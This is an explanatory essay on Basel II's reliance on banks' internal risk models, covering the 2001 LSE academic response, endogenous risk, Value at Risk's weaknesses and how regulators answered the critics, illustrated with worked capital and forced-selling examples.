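# Early academic warnings against Basel II's internal models, and why regulators discounted them

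## Basel II, banks' own risk models and the 2001 consultation

Basel II is an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against the risks they take. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central banks that meets in Basel, Switzerland, published it in June 2004 after five years of drafts and public comment. The Committee cannot make law, so each country writes the agreed standard into its own rules. The main novelty of Basel II was that large banks could use their own estimates of risk to calculate their capital requirements.

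In May 2001, six years before a global banking crisis began, seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics (LSE), sent the Committee a seventeen-page response to the draft agreement. They thought the new rules, though meant to prevent banking crises, would make them more likely.

### Bank capital and the 8% rule of 1988

Suppose a bank makes $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and $8 from its shareholders. The $8 is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the whole loss, but if borrowers fail to repay $10, the shareholders lose everything and the bank cannot repay all its depositors. Capital is a way of funding loans, so a bank that "holds" capital has lent it out along with the deposits.

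Shareholders often want a bank to have less capital than is good for everyone else. The same profit is a higher return on a smaller stake, and much of the cost of a failure falls on depositors, the state that insures them and other banks. Governments therefore set a minimum, called the capital requirement.

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord or Basel I, set the first international minimum for bank capital. The Committee wanted sounder international banks and fairer competition between banks from countries with different rules. Each bank had to multiply every asset by a risk weight, add up the results, and have capital worth at least 8% of the total. At least half of that capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. The only weights were 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. A $100 loan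 to a company had a weight of 100% and so needed $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage had a weight of 50% and needed $4, and a loan to the government of a rich country needed none.

The Committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". The crudest was the single weight for companies. A loan to a firm that would almost certainly repay needed the same $8 as a loan to a firm close to bankruptcy, so a bank could sell the first kind, keep the second, and report the same capital ratio with more risk on its books. Hall (2004), in *Basel II*, cites this practice, which economists call regulatory capital arbitrage, as one reason the Committee decided to replace the 1988 rule. Hall, an economist at Loughborough University, also reprints a list of the accord's faults drawn from his own work of 1989 and 1994, which predates Basel II. The list warns that the accord might contribute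 to credit crunches, breed complacency, and lead banks to respond in destabilising ways.

### Value at Risk and the 1996 amendment

The 1988 accord dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not pay. By the 1990s large banks also traded heavily in shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives, and could lose money when prices moved. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard method for measuring this market risk. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed in a second proposal in April 1995. It made the change final in January 1996, as its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains. For the first time, a bank's internal model, meaning its own statistical model of its risks, could determine part of its capital requirement.

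The models had to produce a number called Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. In one simple method, a bank with a $100 million trading portfolio takes the price changes of the last 500 trading days, applies each day's changes to today's portfolio, and ranks the 500 results from the worst loss to the best gain. The worst 1% is five results, so if the sixth-worst is a loss of $2 million, the one-day VaR at 99% is about $2 million, no matter how much larger the five worst losses were.

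The Committee wanted a 99% VaR over ten trading days, calculated from at least one year of data. It let banks multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which turns $2 million into $6.3 million. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days. If VaR had been steady, the bank in the example would need about $19 million. Supervisors also compared each model's forecasts with the portfolio's actual gains and losses, and could raise the multiplier if the model did badly.

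Banks complained about the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee answered by listing the models' weaknesses. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts. The past is not always a good guide, since volatility and correlations can change abruptly. Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and many value options in simplified ways. The Committee had therefore published several of the academics' complaints about VaR five years before the academics wrote, and had decided to keep the measure and add a cushion on top.

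### The proposal of January 2001

The Committee published a first outline of a replacement for the 1988 accord in June 1999 and a detailed draft on 16 January 2001. In that day's press release, also titled *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, also president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the purpose was to bring capital requirements closer to underlying risks. The Committee wanted capital to stay the same on average, with more for risky banks and less for safe ones. The draft and its supporting papers ran to some 500 pages, according to *The Basel Committee's Proposals for Revised Capital Standards*, a commentary on the draft.

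The Committee organised the draft in three "pillars". Pillar 1 set minimum capital requirements for credit, market and operational risk. Under Pillar 2, supervisors would review how each bank judged its own capital needs and step in where they thought it had too little. Pillar 3 required banks to publish more about their risks and capital, so that investors could penalise the reckless ones.

For credit risk, Pillar 1 gave banks a choice. The simpler option was the standardised approach, in which the risk weight of a company depended on its grade from a credit rating agency such as Standard & Poor's or Moody's. The other was the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which needed a supervisor's permission. Here the bank would grade its borrowers itself and estimate up to three inputs for each loan:

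- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank then loses;
- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount that the borrower owes at that point.

Under the "foundation" version, banks would estimate only the PD. The Committee fixed the LGD, at 50% for an ordinary unsecured loan. Under the "advanced" version, banks would estimate all three inputs.

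A formula then turned the inputs into a risk weight. In the consultative document itself, the Basel Committee's *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), the weight for a company loan is (LGD/50) × BRW, where BRW is a benchmark weight that depends only on the PD:

BRW = 976.5 × N(1.118 × G(PD) + 1.288) × (1 + 0.0470 × (1 − PD)/PD^0.44)

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The middle term estimates the share of borrowers that default in a very bad year. Its two constants come from a model in which a single common factor, roughly the state of the economy, pushes all borrowers up or down together, with a correlation of 20% between them. The model has the bank prepare for a year so bad that only one in 200 is worse. For borrowers with a PD of 1%, the middle term is 0.095, so about 9.5% of them default in such a year. The other terms scale the result and adjust for the maturity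 of the loan, which the foundation version assumes to be three years.

The formula is thus a kind of VaR calculation, but the bank controls less of it than the phrase "own models" suggests. The bank estimates how risky each borrower is, while the Committee sets how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and in 2001 it used one correlation for all companies. The 1996 market-risk rule gave banks more freedom because it let them model the whole portfolio, including correlations.

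The table shows the capital required for a $100 unsecured loan to a company. The IRB rows use an LGD of 50% and leave out a further adjustment for banks with a few very large borrowers.

| Rule | Borrower | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 accord | Any company | 100% | $8.00 |
| 2001 standardised approach | Rated AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.60 |
| 2001 standardised approach | Rated A+ to A− | 50% | $4.00 |
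| 2001 standardised approach | Rated BBB+ to BB− | 100% | $8.00 |
| 2001 standardised approach | Rated below BB− | 150% | $12.00 |
| 2001 standardised approach | Unrated | 100% | $8.00 |
| 2001 IRB approach | PD of 0.03% | 14% | $1.12 |
| 2001 IRB approach | PD of 0.1% | 29% | $2.32 |
| 2001 IRB approach | PD of 1% | 125% | $10.00 |
| 2001 IRB approach | PD of 10% | 482% | $38.56 |

The capital requirement therefore depends heavily on the PD. Lowering a borrower's PD from 1% to 0.1% cuts the capital required for that loan by more than three quarters. The Committee wanted banks to base their estimates on at least five years of history, but it would accept two years when the new rules started, then planned for 2004, and two years can easily miss a recession.

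The last new element was a capital charge for operational risk, defined as losses from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition included lawsuits but not damage to reputation. The Committee offered three methods. In the simplest, a bank would hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of its gross income. In the next, it would split its business into seven lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and apply a separate factor to the size of each. In the most advanced, it would use its own loss records to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are, and supervisors would supply a factor to convert the result into capital. The Committee had not yet settled the factors for the seven lines because it was still waiting for data.

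The Basel Committee asked for comments by 31 May 2001 and planned to finish the accord by the end of that year. In late June it postponed the final text to 2002 and planned another round of consultation first.

### The academic response of 31 May 2001

*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) was a response to the consultation with seven signatories. Five worked at the LSE's Financial Markets Group: Jón Daníelsson, the corresponding author, Charles Goodhart, Felix Muennich, Olivier Renault and Hyun Song Shin. Goodhart had sat on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee until the previous year. Paul Embrechts was a mathematician at ETH Zurich who specialised in extreme losses, and Con Keating belonged to the Finance Development Centre. They signed in a personal capacity. Most of the views in the text came from a conference held by the Financial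 Markets Group and the LSE's Centre for Economic Performance on 16 May, fifteen days before the consultation deadline.

The executive summary makes five arguments. First, rules based on VaR could destabilise an economy and cause crashes that would not otherwise happen, because of endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another. Second, the statistical models in use give biased forecasts, and in particular underestimate how likely different assets are to lose value together, although better measures exist. Third, the seven objected to relying on credit rating agencies, which had given conflicting verdicts on the same borrowers, were unregulated, and did work whose quality outsiders could hardly check. Fourth, they wrote that nobody had the data to model operational risk and that the Committee had made no convincing case for regulating it. Fifth, they argued that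 capital requirements would be procyclical, amplifying the business cycle by falling in booms and rising in recessions, and that the Committee's draft would make this considerably worse.

Model gaming, in which a bank lowers its measured risk without changing its actual risk, appears in the body of the text but is not among the five. The body also includes a worry that supervisors would not have the staff to catch it.

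The paper's tone is harsher than is usual in a consultation, and its introduction ends "Reconsider before it is too late." But Daníelsson and colleagues wrote that the package went a long way towards repairing the old accord. They liked the more risk-sensitive capital ratios, the recognition of techniques for reducing risk, and the emphasis on supervision and market discipline. They also wanted Pillar 2 to be strong, because a supervisor with discretion can relax a requirement in a crisis, when a fixed ratio would force banks to sell assets. Their support for more risk-sensitive ratios is in tension with their fifth argument, because a requirement that closely follows measured risk will also follow the business cycle.

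"An Academic Response to Basel II" was, in its own words, "of an academic nature, and deliberately so". It dealt with the concepts behind the proposal and left the details of implementation to others. The stated reason was its writers' comparative advantage, not a judgement about what mattered most. The paper also left aside whether bank regulation was a good idea. It pointed to alternatives, among them extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare and very large events, but it gave no numerical replacement for any of the Committee's formulas. A committee that had to fill in a risk-weight table within months could agree with much of the paper and still not know which numbers to use.

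### Who else was warning

Other academics had similar concerns, and the seven drew on work that some of their group had already published. In 1999 the academics Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Review* about risk management when each trader's best choice depends on what the others do. In the same year Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann showed how ordinary correlation figures mislead when losses have fat tails. In "The Emperor has no Clothes" (2000), Daníelsson tested the common VaR methods and found their forecasts unreliable. Two papers from 2001, one by Daníelsson and Jean-Pierre Zigrand and one by the same pair with Shin, used model economies to examine what happens to prices when regulators impose VaR limits. Most of this work was theory or statistics, and it included little about how banks and supervisors behave in practice.

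The Basel Committee published comments from about 250 respondents on its page for the consultation, *Basel II* (2001). Only around a dozen were academics or academic groups. Edward Altman and Anthony Saunders, finance professors at New York University, sent 34 pages, and their colleague Lawrence J. White sent 40. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent American panel made up largely of professors who comment on official policy, sent seven pages, and its Latin American counterpart sent six. Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche, whom the Committee listed under the Italian bank Abaxbank, had been working on expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond the VaR threshold. It was one of the measures that critics of VaR considered better.

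Official bodies commented too, including the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago and Richmond. Most of the other comments came from banks, insurers, rating agencies, consultants and their trade associations. The German banks' umbrella body sent a main submission of 150 pages, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association sent 105 pages and the British Bankers' Association sent 100. The LSE response was about as long as the comments from a mid-sized American bank.

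In September 2004, three months after the Committee published the final text, Hall reviewed the concerns that many observers still had and argued that the Committee should have made more use of market discipline. He had earlier worried about the power that the 1999 outline gave to the rating agencies, because of their record in the Asian financial crisis and because three firms dominated the industry.

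## Endogenous risk

The first argument in the academic response was that rules based on VaR could cause market crashes. It depends on the idea of endogenous risk, which two of the seven signatories, Daníelsson and Shin, explained at more length a year later in *Endogenous Risk* (2002). They define it as the risk from shocks that arise and grow inside the financial system, while exogenous risk comes from shocks that arrive from outside. An earthquake that ruins a bank's borrowers is an exogenous shock, but when falling share prices force traders to sell, the further falls that result are endogenous.

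Endogenous risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Daníelsson and Shin's example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000 and stayed shut for more than 18 months. When the bridge moved, everyone on it shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further. Engineers later found that up to 156 people hardly moved it but ten more made the sway grow sharply, so a test with one walker would have found nothing wrong.

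Endogenous risk differs from correlation, contagion and procyclicality. Correlation measures how closely two prices have moved together, whatever the cause. Contagion is the spread of distress from one institution or market to another, for example when a failed bank cannot repay other banks. Endogenous risk needs no failure and can arise in a single market where solvent traders all sell. Procyclicality concerns the business cycle and usually works through lending over years, whereas forced selling can end within days. The terms overlap in practice, since forced selling can deepen a downturn, and Daníelsson sometimes used "procyclicality" for both forced selling and the lending cycle.

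### From weather forecasts to crashes

The argument of Daníelsson and colleagues has four steps:

1. Risk models treat volatility as a given, like the weather. A forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains.
2. Market prices depend on what traders do, so volatility depends on it too.
3. In calm times traders differ and their trades largely cancel out. In a crisis, traders with similar models and similar limits sell the same things at the same time.
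4. A regulator who makes banks use such models makes them more alike, and so can turn a fall in prices into a crash.

*On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* (Daníelsson, 2003) contrasts market risk with the weather. Taking an umbrella because rain is likely doesn't change the chance of rain, however many people do it. But if you read that markets have become riskier and sell some shares, you push the price down slightly, and if thousands of people do the same, the price falls a lot.

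Most people accept that large sales move prices but disagree about how much this matters. The seven academics conceded that ignoring the effect does little harm in calm markets, but argued that bank regulation exists for crises. Models are estimated from past prices, most of which come from periods when traders behaved differently from one another. Once traders start to behave alike, the old data no longer describe the market.

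A better model would not solve the problem by itself. When a bank sells assets, it pushes down the value of what other banks own but does not pay for their losses, so it has no reason to hold back even if it foresees them. The academics therefore thought that banks needed regulating, but they objected to using VaR to do it.

### Ten banks with the same limit

Suppose a bank owns only shares and has a one-day 99% VaR limit of $10 million. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations happens on one day in a hundred. When the standard deviation, or daily volatility, is 1%, the bank can hold at most $10 million / (2.33 × 1%), or $429 million of shares. If bad news raises the volatility estimate to 1.5%, the maximum holding falls to $10 million / (2.33 × 1.5%), or $286 million, and a bank that was at its limit must sell $143 million of shares.

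Suppose also that every $100 million of forced selling lowers the price by 0.3%. This number is made up, but forced selling lowers prices by some amount in any market. If a single bank sells, the price falls by about 0.4%, which is less than an ordinary day's movement, and nothing more happens.

If ten such banks sell, their sales total $1,430 million and the price falls by 4.3%. Each bank loses about $12 million on the shares it has kept, more than the $10 million loss it expected to exceed only one day in a hundred. The banks' own sales caused this loss, and the price fall also feeds into the next volatility estimate. The table assumes that each bank uses a common method to update its variance estimate every day, with a weight of 94% on the old estimate and 6% on the square of the latest price change.

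| Day | Estimated daily volatility | Most that each bank may hold | Each bank sells | Price falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | $429 million | nothing | 0% |
| 1 | 1.50% | $286 million | $143 million | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.79% | $239 million | $35 million | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.76% | $244 million | nothing | 0% |

The selling stops on the third day, after a total fall of about 5%. If the market were half as deep, the same sale would move the price twice as far, and the total fall would be about 14%. The fall more than doubles because extra selling raises measured risk, which causes more selling.

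The same example shows a weakness in the argument, because the outcome depends on how many banks are at their limits and who is willing to buy.

### Who buys when banks must sell

The models cited in the response are meant to derive the price impact from the behaviour of buyers. The simplest is in Daníelsson and Zigrand's *What Happens When You Regulate Risk?* (2003), first circulated in 2001. Everyone trades one safe asset and some risky ones at the first of two dates, and the assets pay out at the second. Some traders are regulated institutions, such as banks, and others are unregulated, such as hedge funds. Both kinds vary in how much they dislike risk. There are also "noise traders", who buy or sell for reasons outside the model. The regulated institutions have a VaR limit, which amounts to a cap on the variance of each portfolio because the model assumes normally distributed payoffs.

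With one risky asset, an institution holds

(m − R × p) / ((a + f) × s²)

where m is the expected payoff, p is the price, R is the return on the safe asset, s² is the variance of the payoff and a is the institution's aversion to risk. The term f is zero until the VaR limit binds, and then it rises until the holding fits within the limit. The limit thus makes a bold institution act like a cautious one. The market price is

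p = (m − k × s² × Q) / R

where Q is the amount that the institutions must hold between them after the noise traders have placed their orders, and 1/k is the sum of 1/(a + f) over all the institutions.

If two institutions have risk aversions of 1 and 4 and face no limits, 1/k is 1 + 0.25, so k is 0.8. If a limit forces the first to act as if its risk aversion were also 4, 1/k falls to 0.5 and k rises to 2. Buyers then demand a discount 2.5 times as large for holding the same assets.

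Liquidity, the ease of selling without moving the price much, disappears as institutions reach their limits. When noise traders sell, the institutions that mind risk least would normally buy most of what is on offer, but some of them reach their limits and have to stop. What they can't buy must go to more cautious buyers, who want a lower price. Each further sale brings more institutions to their limits, so the price falls faster as selling continues. Unless some institutions have no limits, in which case there is always a price at which someone buys, there is an amount of selling that institutions are not allowed to absorb at any price, and the market stops working.

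The rule also makes assets with unrelated payoffs move together, because a bank that reaches its limit after one asset falls in price cuts its holdings of the others too. Cautious institutions end up holding more risk than they would without the rule, because they take on the risk that bolder institutions are no longer allowed to hold.

Most of these results come from the assumption that binding limits reduce the total willingness to bear risk. Daníelsson and Zigrand acknowledge this, and the assumption is plausible, but it means that the model shows the direction of the effect and little about its size.

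The model also contains a result that supports VaR limits. Daníelsson and Zigrand imagine a crisis in which all firms suddenly need cash and ask their shareholders to lend it. Shareholders who have borrowed heavily to buy shares have none to lend, and if the shortfall is too big, the economy's whole output is lost. VaR limits make such a crisis less likely because they stop institutions from building up huge positions with borrowed money, though they can make it more likely if too many institutions are exempt. The abstract of the first version of *What happens when you regulate risk?* already reported that VaR rules make one form of systemic crisis less likely, but also make prices more volatile and reduce liquidity. The response to the Basel Committee described these drawbacks and left out the benefit, which made the theory seem more hostile to VaR rules than it was.

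### What the simulations showed

A second group of models tracks prices over time. In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated an economy with and without a VaR limit on traders. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile. The 2001 version, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, also found that the limit made price slumps deeper and longer. These results supported the response's claim that the rules could worsen a crash, but they came from simulated economies, and a sceptical regulator could fairly ask whether real banks resembled the simulated ones.

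Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, later produced a version with an exact solution. Its banks do not mind risk at all, so any change in their behaviour comes from the rule, which requires each bank's VaR to be no larger than its capital. The other buyers are "value investors", who buy more as the price falls further below what they think the asset is worth. The volatility of the price is

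F × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w)

where F is the volatility that outside news would cause by itself, w is the size of the value investors relative to the banks' capital, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral.

The three economists set F at 40% a year. If w is 1, the formula gives a volatility of 28%, because the banks absorb shocks. If the banks then lose two thirds of their capital, w rises to 3 and volatility rises to 59%. If they lose nearly everything, volatility returns to 40%, because almost no banks are left to make forced sales. An asset can therefore look unusually safe while banks are doing well, and a model that uses recent prices will record it as low risk. The parameters were rough guesses, and the economists planned to estimate them from data later.

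Banks with VaR limits reduce volatility most of the time but increase it greatly after large losses. This claim is more balanced than the one in the 2001 response.

### The crashes of 1987 and 1998

The response offered two real cases, the first of which was the stock market crash of October 1987. Many American funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance to limit their losses. They copied the effect of a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, by selling stock index futures whenever the market fell and buying them back when it rose. This works as long as someone is willing to buy the futures.

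Citing the Brady Commission, the presidential inquiry into the 1987 crash, Daníelsson reports that $60 billion to $90 billion was in formal portfolio insurance, about 3% of the market's value. The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Portfolio insurance called for $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday 19 October the market had its largest one-day fall on record. Futures traded far below the price of the shares they represented, so portfolio insurance failed when the funds most needed it.

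Economists still disagree about why the crash happened. Richard Roll pointed out that all the major markets fell together, which a practice of American funds does not obviously explain. Daníelsson answered that other markets follow the American one, and that daily data are too coarse to show which moved first. He accepted that several factors probably contributed.

The second case was the fall of the dollar in October 1998. Interest rates were much lower in Japan than in the United States, so banks, hedge funds and some ordinary companies borrowed yen and bought dollar assets. They earned the difference in interest and also gained as the dollar rose. Many people expected it to go from about 130 yen to 150 or even 200. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August, the dollar weakened instead. Some traders had standing orders to sell if it fell to a certain level, and others had to undo hedges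 on options that lapsed at set prices. Each sale set off others, and the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, or about 15%.

In both the 1987 crash and October 1998, people with the same positions and similar selling rules made a fall much worse, but neither episode is good evidence that bank regulation has this effect. The 1987 crash happened before the first Basel Accord, and funds used portfolio insurance by choice. The 1996 market-risk rules were in force by October 1998, but the academics blamed the popularity of the yen trade and did not claim that capital requirements had forced anyone to sell.

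### Why more disclosure might not help

Disclosure is one possible remedy, and Pillar 3 of the Basel proposals relied on it to discipline banks. Banks might be more careful if they knew that many others held the same position. Daníelsson and colleagues thought the case for disclosure was weaker than most people assumed, and drew on Morris and Shin's work on traders who have to guess what other traders will do.

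A trader who thinks a currency is overvalued profits from selling it only if enough others sell too. A public announcement helps each trader guess whether they will, because everyone has seen it and knows that everyone else has too. A small remark by an official can therefore set off heavy selling. Private information has less of this effect because it differs from trader to trader, which makes their decisions less coordinated.

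The response separated two kinds of disclosure. The academics favoured having banks report their positions to a regulator, which could then set better capital charges or supply money early in a crisis. If the regulator publishes the total, banks know more about the state of the market, which could prevent some crises. But they also become more alike, which could make the remaining crises worse. Morris and Shin concluded that more transparency has an ambiguous effect when markets are already nervous.

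This applies only partly to Pillar 3, because the Basel proposal asked each bank to publish information about itself, while the academics worried mainly about published totals for the whole market. They reasonably asked the Committee for a proper argument that more disclosure is good, but they did not show that the proposed disclosures would do harm.

### Objections, and what officials replied

Officials who answered the argument did so in speeches. Daníelsson quoted two of them in March 2003, along with the finance professor Philippe Jorion, who had defended VaR.

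Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that the Fed's own examiners had seen banks measure VaR in very different ways, and that banks also differed in customers, products and appetite for risk. He therefore thought the models were unlikely to cause herding. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found supporting evidence in the daily trading revenues of six large American banks, which had an average correlation of only 12% between January 1998 and March 2000.

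Daníelsson replied that an average correlation is weak evidence about a crisis. The 27-month period included the turmoil of autumn 1998, but a few weeks of identical behaviour can easily disappear in an average over that long. Differences between the models also matter less than Ferguson suggested. Two banks' models can put VaR at $10 million and $20 million and still both show that it has risen by half. In their own paper, the academics had complained that VaR models give widely different answers for the same portfolio. This is compatible with their claim that banks act alike only if the models' estimates move in the same direction at the same time. That is likely when the models all use recent prices, but the response did not test it.

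Ferguson also argued that risk models would never be the main influence on what banks do. Andrew Crockett, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, made the related point in 2003 that the capital requirements were only minimums. A bank well above the minimum need not sell when its VaR rises. This is the most important objection, and Daníelsson and Zigrand's model is consistent with it in normal times, when the limits do not bind. The two sides disagreed over how many banks reach a limit in a crisis, and neither had data on this.

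Banks set VaR limits for their own trading desks, and lenders demand more collateral when prices become volatile. Both can force sales long before a bank reaches its legal minimum capital, so these private limits may matter more than the regulator's. They make a spiral of selling more likely, but they also weaken the case against Basel II, because they would exist without it. Blaming the regulation requires evidence that it added something to what banks were already doing.

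Unregulated buyers are another possible safeguard. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, hedge funds are the natural buyers when banks have to sell, so the two economists warned against proposals to regulate them. But hedge funds can be buyers of last resort only if they have money left. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the largest casualty of the 1998 turmoil, had borrowed so much that lenders' demands for cash forced it to sell as prices fell.

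Jorion's main complaint was that the critics had no realistic alternative, and that having no capital requirement at all was worse. He also said there was no evidence that VaR-based systems destabilise markets. Daníelsson replied that Jorion had no hard evidence for his side either. Both were right about the evidence in 2002, and a regulator who had already spent three years on a proposal would naturally give it the benefit of the doubt.

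The Basel Committee offered a partial answer in July 2002, when it said that banks using the IRB approach should run stress tests to address concerns that capital requirements would follow the cycle. But such a test estimates what would happen to one bank if prices fell, and leaves out how the responses of that bank and all the others would affect prices. In 2000 the Committee on the Global Financial System, a separate group of central bankers, had considered combining stress tests across banks, but doubted that the conditions for doing so usefully existed. In April 2003 Daníelsson and Zigrand concluded from the Basel Committee's documents and statements that it still treated market prices as unaffected by its rules.

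Some regulators did act on the problem when they faced it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. When shares fell again in the summer of 2002, the authorities weakened the test so that insurers would not have to sell. These changes were consistent with the academics' argument, but they applied to insurers and were made as emergency exceptions to the rule.

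### Forced selling since 2007

During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, large financial firms quickly sold assets and paid down debt. Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand cite 2010 work by Tobias Adrian and Shin, which found that the main firms dependent on market funding were cutting their borrowing aggressively. It also suggested that these firms' willingness to bear risk set market prices. This fits the prediction that banks shed risk together when their capital falls.

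It does not show that VaR limits were the reason. A bank that has lost much of its capital has to sell assets or raise money under any capital rule, including the flat 8% of 1988. Many lenders were also refusing to renew their loans at the time. To separate these causes, one would need to compare banks that faced VaR limits with similar banks that did not.

Measured risk also jumped in ways that outside news does not easily explain. Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop (2012), in *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics*, point out that the VIX index, which measures how volatile investors expect American shares to be, more than quadrupled after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. It tripled in May 2010 and again in August 2011, during the European debt crisis. They attribute such jumps to self-fulfilling beliefs about risk. This supports the academics' view that risk is endogenous, but it gives a cause other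 than VaR rules.

Supervisors have since treated forced selling under VaR rules as a real danger. When markets fell in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic, volatility rose so sharply that banks faced a jump in their VaR-based capital requirements. In April the European Central Bank temporarily reduced the part of the multiplier that supervisors set, so that banks could keep buying and selling for their customers.

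The British government bond market had a similar spiral in September 2022, though no bank capital rule caused it. Pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds had to provide more collateral and sold bonds to raise the cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought bonds until the funds had reduced their borrowing.

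## Value at Risk, extreme losses and operational risk

The second argument in the academic response was that VaR was the wrong measure for setting capital, and that the usual models estimated it badly. This argument holds even if banks' trades never move prices. Several of the seven academics' complaints concerned the 1996 market-risk rule, which the 2001 draft kept. They expected the same faults to do more harm in credit and operational risk, where losses are small in most years and huge in a few.

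### What a quantile leaves out

VaR is a quantile, a cut-off between common and rare outcomes. Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that a bank with a VaR of $1 million could have a worst possible loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million.

VaR was still an improvement on volatility, the traditional measure. Daníelsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, compared two investments. One had a volatility of 1 and a 99% VaR of 2. The other usually changed little in value but sometimes lost a lot, so its volatility was only 0.7 while its VaR was 7. The second investment looks safer when risk is measured by volatility, but its higher VaR reflects the large losses. However, a 99% VaR also understates the risk when the large loss is rarer than one in a hundred.

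Unlike Value at Risk, expected shortfall depends on the size of extreme losses. In the earlier example with 500 days of past prices, it is the average of the five worst results (the worst 1%), so it rises if any of those five gets worse. A bank also finds it harder to lower its measured risk by pushing losses beyond the quantile.

### Two bonds that are riskier together

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions held together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Four mathematicians, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, argued in 1999 that any sensible measure should have this property, because a merger does not create extra risk. VaR is not always subadditive, whereas expected shortfall is.

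Suppose that two bonds each lose 100 with a probability of 0.9% and otherwise lose nothing, and that their defaults are independent.

| Holding | Chance of a loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.9% | 0 | 90 |
| Both bonds | 1.79% | 100 | 101 |
| Twice as much of one bond | 0.9% | 0 | 180 |

Each bond has a 99% VaR of zero because it defaults, losing 100, only 0.9% of the time. If defaults are independent, the chance that at least one of the two bonds defaults is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, which is more than 1%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. For one bond, those cases consist of 0.9% with a loss of 100 and 0.1% with no loss, so the average is 90. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.0081% of cases and exactly one defaults in the rest of the worst 1%, so the average is about 101, well below the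 total of 180 for the two bonds measured separately.

A bank that adds the VaRs of its two bond desks would report no risk. Using VaR also encourages concentration, since the bank can bring its VaR back to zero by selling one bond and doubling its holding of the other.

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that VaR is subadditive for most practical purposes, meaning that a portfolio's VaR is no greater than the sum of its parts' VaRs. Whether this holds depends on the tail index α, where the chance of a loss larger than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α), so a lower index means a fatter tail. If two independent assets have the same index, the VaR of the pair is about 2^(1/α) times the VaR of one. That is 1.26 times with an index of 3, so diversification lowers VaR, but four times with an index of 0.5, so diversification raises it. The dividing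 line is an index of 1, and most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5.

This was a retreat from the 2001 response, which had said that VaR is not subadditive for the risks Basel II covered. The response's corresponding author was among those who changed position. There are still important exceptions, including currencies with a fixed exchange rate that occasionally devalue, some options, and risky bonds that pay steadily until they default. *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (Danielsson, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) later added that historical simulation, which replays past price changes, can also produce failures of subadditivity because it has so few extreme observations to work with.

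Basel II's main credit formula avoided the problem differently. It set a capital charge for each loan and added the charges up, so two loans together never needed more capital than they did separately. The criticism therefore applied much more to banks' own portfolio models than to the IRB approach.

### Ten-day losses and one year of data

The Committee required a ten-day VaR in case a bank could not sell its positions for two weeks. The square-root rule, which multiplies the one-day VaR by 3.16, is correct only if returns follow a normal distribution, are independent from day to day and always have the same volatility. Real returns break all three conditions. Daníelsson thought the true multiple could easily be half or double 3.16, so a one-day VaR of $1 million might mean a ten-day VaR of about $1.5 million or $6 million.

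"An Academic Response to Basel II" called the rule of multiplying one-day Value at Risk by the square root of ten arbitrary, without saying whether it gave too high or too low a figure. If returns are independent but fat-tailed, the right multiple is 10^(1/α), which is about 1.8 for a tail index of 4, so the rule would make banks hold too much capital. If volatility rises during the ten days, the rule would make them hold too little. Banks could not reliably estimate ten-day losses directly either, because a year of data contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, and Daníelsson put the minimum for a 99% estimate at 3,000 days. Risk managers told him that they understood the problem but used the rule because regulators demanded a ten-day figure.

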